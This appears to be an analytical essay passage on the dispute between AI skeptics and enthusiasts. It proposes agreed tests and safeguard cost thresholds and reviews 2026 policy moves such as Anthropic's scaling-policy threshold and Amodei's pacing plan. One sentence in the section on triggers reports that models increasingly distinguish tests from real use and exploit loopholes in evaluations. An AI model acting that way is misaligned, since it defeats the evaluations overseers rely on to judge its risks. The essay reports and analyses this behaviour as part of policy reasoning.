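Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, reached a far more alarming conclusion than Marcus did from a similar premise. Both connect the success to the fact that a computer could check the answers, but they disagree about how much important work can be checked this way, especially in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a post in which Yudkowsky says the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky thinks this includes AI research, which would let AI improve itself. He and Marcus would learn more about their disagreement from a test of whether AI research can be checked this way than from another theorem.

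Yudkowsky adds that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI merely happened to solve a famous problem that suited it. He also notes that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Their surprise is good evidence that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than they thought. But in 2023 the concerned participants had said that solving a problem of this class would, if anything, leave them a little less worried. A warning sign works only if people agree beforehand on what they will conclude from it.

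### Four tests that both sides could sign

A performance test could show whether current AI agents can do a professional programmer's everyday work. Skeptics and enthusiasts would jointly choose a group of companies and draw 400 tasks at random from those that arrive after the model's release. They would assign half to an agent and half to the companies' own staff. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing who did each task. Each side could suggest how to set up the agent, within a budget equal to the cost of the staff. Because some real tasks are impossible, the comparison with staff matters more than the agent's raw score. If both succeed on about 80% of tasks, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 4 percentage points.

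Skeptics would concede if the agent came within 10 points of the staff, and enthusiasts would concede if it trailed by more than 30. A gap of 10 to 30 points would leave the question open. Both sides would also sign a table of likelihoods.

| Result | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent within 10 points of staff, or ahead | 90% | 5% |
| Agent 10 to 30 points behind | 8% | 25% |
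| Agent more than 30 points behind | 2% | 70% |

With these numbers, a strong result would raise a skeptic's estimate from 20% to 82% and an enthusiast's from 80% to 99%. A very weak result would lower the skeptic's to 1% and the enthusiast's to 10%. Either result would shrink the gap from 60 percentage points to 17 or less.

To test generality, each side could invent five subjects, such as a programming language, the tax code of an imaginary country or a system of musical notation. They would write a manual for each and keep it secret until the test. The model and a group of college graduates would then have a week to learn each subject and solve problems in it. To meet Marcus's objection about verifiability, at least half of the subjects should have problems whose answers a computer can't grade. The skeptics could make their subjects as strange as they liked, as long as the graduates could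 learn them.

Skeptics would concede if the model matched the median graduate in nine of the ten subjects, and enthusiasts would concede if it fell clearly short in five. Landgrebe and Smith should accept these terms, since they predict that models will fail on material absent from their training text. The model's success would refute that prediction, but not their broader thesis that AGI is impossible.

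The two sides could settle their dispute over pace by checking the 80% time horizon at the end of 2027. METR's estimate for the best model in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours. By the end of 2027, the horizon will reach about 140 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 22 hours if it doubles every seven months. A threshold of 55 hours is about midway between those forecasts in number of doublings. An evaluator both sides trust would need new tasks of about that length. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would take more than 8,000 hours of skilled work, so the sides would first have to find the money.

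The result would settle how fast this kind of ability had grown, but not whether AI will soon transform its own development. To address that question, the evaluator should add several month-long research projects with no fixed method, since these were what swayed the superforecasters in METR's pilot. Human researchers should attempt the same projects with the same computing budget, so that nobody can dismiss an AI's failure by saying the projects were too hard.

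A test of impact needs at least two thresholds, because a single high one would not separate a forecast of 3% growth from one of 9%. The signers could ask whether inflation-adjusted US output will grow by an average of more than 5% a year from 2031 to 2035, and whether it will exceed its previous peak by at least 10% in any year through 2035. Rosenberg and colleagues used a similar comparison with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession would not count. The terms should exclude growth from mobilizing for a war and specify which official data release to use, because governments revise their figures.

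Skeptics who expect weak links to hold back growth would concede on near-term impact if output passed both thresholds, and enthusiasts who expect explosive growth within a decade would concede if it passed neither. If it passed only the 5% threshold, Moll and Imas would have been somewhat too cautious and the forecasters of explosive growth much too bold. The signers would not know the result until 2036.

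## What lasting disagreement means for AI safety debate and policy

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before anyone knows whether it has transformed the economy. They can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI might cause a loss of 1,000 units, in money or some other measure of harm, and a safeguard would cut that loss in half. If p is the probability of the loss, the safeguard saves 500 × p units on average, so it is worth buying when

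p > cost / 500

Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss of 500 units. If it costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the danger above 0.2%, but if it costs 100 units, it is worthwhile only above 20%. Two people who put the danger at 1% and 40% should therefore agree to buy the safeguard at 1 unit but will disagree about buying it at 100. The first should pay up to 5 units and the second up to 200, so their disagreement matters only for prices between 5 and 200 units.

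Side benefits also lower the probability needed to justify a safeguard. A safeguard that costs 20 units and has no side benefits is worthwhile only above 4%. If it also prevents 15 units of ordinary harm, such as data theft, the threshold falls to 1%.

### Whether guesses about catastrophe should guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) opposes any use of these probabilities in public policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from physics and thousands of small impacts. Human extinction caused by AI resembles no past event, and no theory predicts it, so forecasters can only guess. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter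 of the AI experts estimated 12% or higher, and a quarter estimated 0.25% or lower.

Forecasters' track records don't show whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts for the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, to reliably show that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

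They also argue that it is illegitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that turns down the 100-unit safeguard is acting as though the danger were below 20%, even if it never states a number. Rough guesses are also good enough for some decisions. At the tournament's estimates, an AI expert who puts the risk at 0.25% should still buy the 1-unit safeguard, while one who puts it at 12% should pay up to 60 units. Narayanan and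 Kapoor's criticism is most convincing for expensive policies, where the right choice depends on whose guess is correct.

Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's later practice of labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority. The objection seems right, because a risk can be speculative simply because nobody has had a chance to observe it, and it may still be large.

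Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their standards of evidence than most people who share her worries do. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumors that a perfect reasoner would use, because real people are biased. These strict norms help science produce facts that people can accept whatever their priors, but they also make it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra guesses that looser norms would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI rules. But she also thinks the strict norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. She hopes researchers will reach a consensus on AI risks in time to support serious technical standards.

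One compromise is to require stronger evidence for more restrictive measures. Courts already do this, since a judge needs less evidence to approve a search than a jury needs to convict. A government could use today's uncertain forecasts to justify requiring companies to report on risks, but wait for something closer to scientific consensus before banning a type of model. This would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor more than it would satisfy Cotra, who fears the consensus might come too late.

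Williams is a skeptic about the speed and scale of AI progress, but not its direction. He considers none of the skeptical arguments decisive, so he thinks skeptics must allow that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

This concession could change both sides' estimates considerably. Suppose a skeptic gives the enthusiasts a 10% chance of being right, and thinks the danger is 40% if they are. The skeptic's overall estimate must then be at least 4%, even if there is no danger otherwise, so the skeptic should be willing to pay at least 20 units for the safeguard. To stay at 1%, the skeptic could give the enthusiasts at most a 2.5% chance of being right. Enthusiasts should make the same allowance. Someone who puts the danger at 40% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow, and thinks the two are equally likely, should have an overall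 estimate of 20.5%, which makes the 100-unit safeguard barely worth buying.

### Measures that both camps accept

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

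The statement, published in Asterisk, lists 11 points of agreement, about half of them on policy. Both groups think that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that a rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

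Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls can manage AI's effects even if alignment stays unsolved. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail once AI becomes far more capable than people, so it treats alignment as essential. Both views support more alignment research and better controls for today's systems, though for different reasons.

The policy points have lasted better than some of the forecasts. In 2025 everyone who signed thought AI that could do virtually everything top humans can would probably not arrive before 2029. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have since moved their forecasts much earlier and may no longer agree. But the signers chose policies they considered sensible in any future, so a change in forecasts gives neither side a reason to withdraw its support.

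AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted some of these measures, through rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. These rules resemble the 1-unit safeguard, and agreement on them doesn't show that they are enough. Someone whose estimate is 40% would still expect rejecting the 100-unit safeguard to lose 100 units on average.

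Agreement on very broad goals can also leave policy disputes unresolved. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with meaningful control, and enough stability among rival powers to bring that about. Few people would object to either goal, but they could still disagree about whether to slow development.

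### Acting now, waiting or agreeing on a trigger

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A conditional commitment can reduce both risks. People agree now on what they will do if a specified result appears, and do nothing costly until it does. Suppose a test next year has an 80% chance of giving a warning if the 1,000-unit loss is coming and a 10% chance of giving one if it isn't. The table shows the average net value of four policies for the 100-unit safeguard, as calculated by people who put the probability of the loss at 1%, 10% and 40%.

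| Policy | At 1% | At 10% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard now | −95 | −50 | +100 |
| Never buy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy it only after a warning | −7 | +23 | +122 |
| Buy it only after a warning, if waiting halves its effect | −9 | +3 | +42 |

The people at 10% and 40% disagree about buying the safeguard now, but both do best with the trigger if waiting has no downside. The person at 1% shouldn't sign, because the safeguard is worthwhile only above 20% and a warning would raise their estimate to just 7.5%. The test has a likelihood ratio of 8, and it would need a ratio of about 25 to bring them to 20%.

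For the person at 40%, the trigger is better than buying now only if waiting reduces the safeguard's effect by less than about 14%. People who expect fast progress will probably expect a larger loss, so a trigger may not satisfy those who are most worried. A government could limit the loss by preparing now, for example by training evaluators or drafting emergency rules. If waiting would otherwise halve the safeguard's effect, even the person at 10% should pay up to 20 units now for preparation that keeps it at full strength.

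The test may also miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the test caught the danger only 40% of the time, the trigger would be worth 58 units to the person at 40%, and that person would do better to buy immediately.

### A threshold met on expectation

AI companies have written conditional commitments of their own. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold would be met if the company's models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

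Doubling progress is harder than doubling researchers' output, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold on expectation. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

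Letting a company meet a threshold based on what it expects from future models leaves more time to prepare, but it also brings back the disagreement that a trigger is meant to bypass. A skeptic and an enthusiast could accept all of Anthropic's data and still disagree about whether it has met the threshold, because they expect different things from its next models. Outsiders also can't easily check an expectation, so a company that dislikes the consequences of meeting a threshold could say that it expects slower progress. Anthropic instead announced early that it had met the threshold, although a suspicious reader might note that a company about to sell shares has reasons to predict rapid progress.

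Thresholds that depend on observation need careful wording too. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That is below a threshold of 2 if the rule uses the central figure, but above it if the rule uses the top of the interval. Whoever writes the threshold should choose the rule before seeing the data. A policy could also have two stages, with cheap measures starting when the company expects to cross the threshold and expensive ones starting when an outside evaluator finds that it has.

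What happens after a company meets its threshold also matters. Anthropic promises an outside review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and leaves out important information. Under that wording, expecting future models to cross it may not require a review of any current one. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If others are close, it makes no such general promise, because it thinks a careful company that stopped alone could let the least careful ones set the pace.

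Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptably low, whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal account, explains that the company could always revise those commitments, though many people thought they were binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. A trigger for pausing that depends on what competitors do will rarely stop anyone in a close race unless a law or an agreement binds them all.

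### The fight over pacing AI development

Much of the 2026 policy debate has been about "pacing", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* argues that the biggest question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

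In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Senate negotiators were also working that month on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

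On November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

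Amodei still opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible, thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, while he proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei calls such steps experiments and notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A long wait would therefore hurt a company much more if its rivals didn't have to wait too.

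The value of a wait depends on how fast AI is progressing, which is disputed. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by 77% in 90 days. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by 34%. Someone who believes progress is fast therefore expects a 90-day wait to hold back a larger jump in ability than a skeptic does. The same law may seem urgent to one and unnecessary to the other, even if they agree about how dangerous a given ability would be.

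David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $20 billion and 40% if it earned $50 million.

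Someone could expect superintelligence in 2027 and still object that Amodei's rules would crush small companies. According to Parekh, the framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's complaint if lawmakers keep that limit. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small companies would leave a serious gap if small models will soon be dangerous, but otherwise it would remove much of the cost of the rules at little risk. Sacks and Amodei would make more progress by forecasting what small models will be able to do than by arguing about Amodei's motives.

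Those motives are poor evidence about whether the plan is good, since it could be bad even if Amodei is sincere. A company that believed in the danger would ask for rules, but so might one that wanted to burden its rivals. The plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training too, which counts somewhat against the idea that it is only meant to hurt competitors.

### Why doubting AI's capabilities doesn't make it safe

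Whichever kind of skepticism about AI capabilities is right, AI would still pose some dangers. But many people treat "AI is overhyped" and "AI is safe" as a pair, and learning that two claims go together can polarize people on both.

| What a person doubts | A danger that remains |
|---|---|
| Performance: AI does its work well | People rely on it anyway, and it makes serious mistakes |
| Generality: AI has broad ability | Someone uses a narrow skill, such as hacking, to do great harm |
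| Pace: AI will improve quickly | Systems already in use cause harm |
| Impact: AI will transform the economy | A single disaster is severe even though growth stays at 2% |

Doubt about AI's performance can be a reason for stricter rules. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to take 1,000 actions on a power grid. A skeptic who thinks the agent gets one action in 100 wrong expects ten mistakes, while an enthusiast who thinks it gets one in 10,000 wrong sees about a 10% chance of any mistake. The skeptic therefore has more reason to keep the agent off the grid. Kapoor and colleagues thought AI might still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance, which fits their agreement to keep it away from critical systems.

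Codebreaking is a narrow but dangerous skill. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. Someone who thinks AI has no general intelligence could share their concern.

An enthusiast who expects superintelligence to be easy to control could therefore oppose rules that a skeptic about superintelligence supports.

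### How to argue while the disagreement lasts

A person who opposes an audit because "AI is overhyped" should say which claim they doubt. Doubts about whether AI will speed up economic growth, for example, have little to do with an audit that looks for hacking ability. Someone who demands a waiting period because AI proved a famous theorem should likewise explain why success in mathematics implies rapid progress in AI research.

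Both sides should also say beforehand what would change their minds, and lawmakers can write those conditions into a statute. For example, a waiting period could expire after three years unless outside evaluators find that AI is still speeding up AI research by a stated amount, and lengthen automatically if they find a larger speed-up. An expiry date would reduce the risk that Bengio and colleagues see in acting early, because a measure that doesn't work would lapse unless evidence justified keeping it.

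These tests will require evidence that companies now keep secret. Anthropic's policy provides a partial model. When it requires an outside review, reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the risk report, have 30 days to comment publicly, and judge whether the company left out too much. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of a trust that helps govern the company, so a reader who distrusts the company may distrust them too. The licensed testers that Amodei proposes could help if a government or a joint panel of skeptics and enthusiasts chose them. Some data would have to stay confidential, but the testers could publish their conclusions and say how much those conclusions depended on the confidential data.

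People should also count the harm from both false alarms and dismissed warnings. False alarms waste money and may make people less willing to heed the next warning. Dismissing a warning can let a preventable disaster happen. The two are hard to compare fairly because when a safeguard prevents a disaster, the warning that prompted it can look like a false alarm.

The number of false alarms is also a poor guide to whether people were right to act. Suppose ten separate dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and a safeguard against each costs 20 units and halves the loss. Buying all ten safeguards costs 200 units and saves 500 on average, although about nine of the ten warnings will turn out to be false. Someone who dismissed every warning would be right about nine times out of ten but would leave people 300 units worse off on average.
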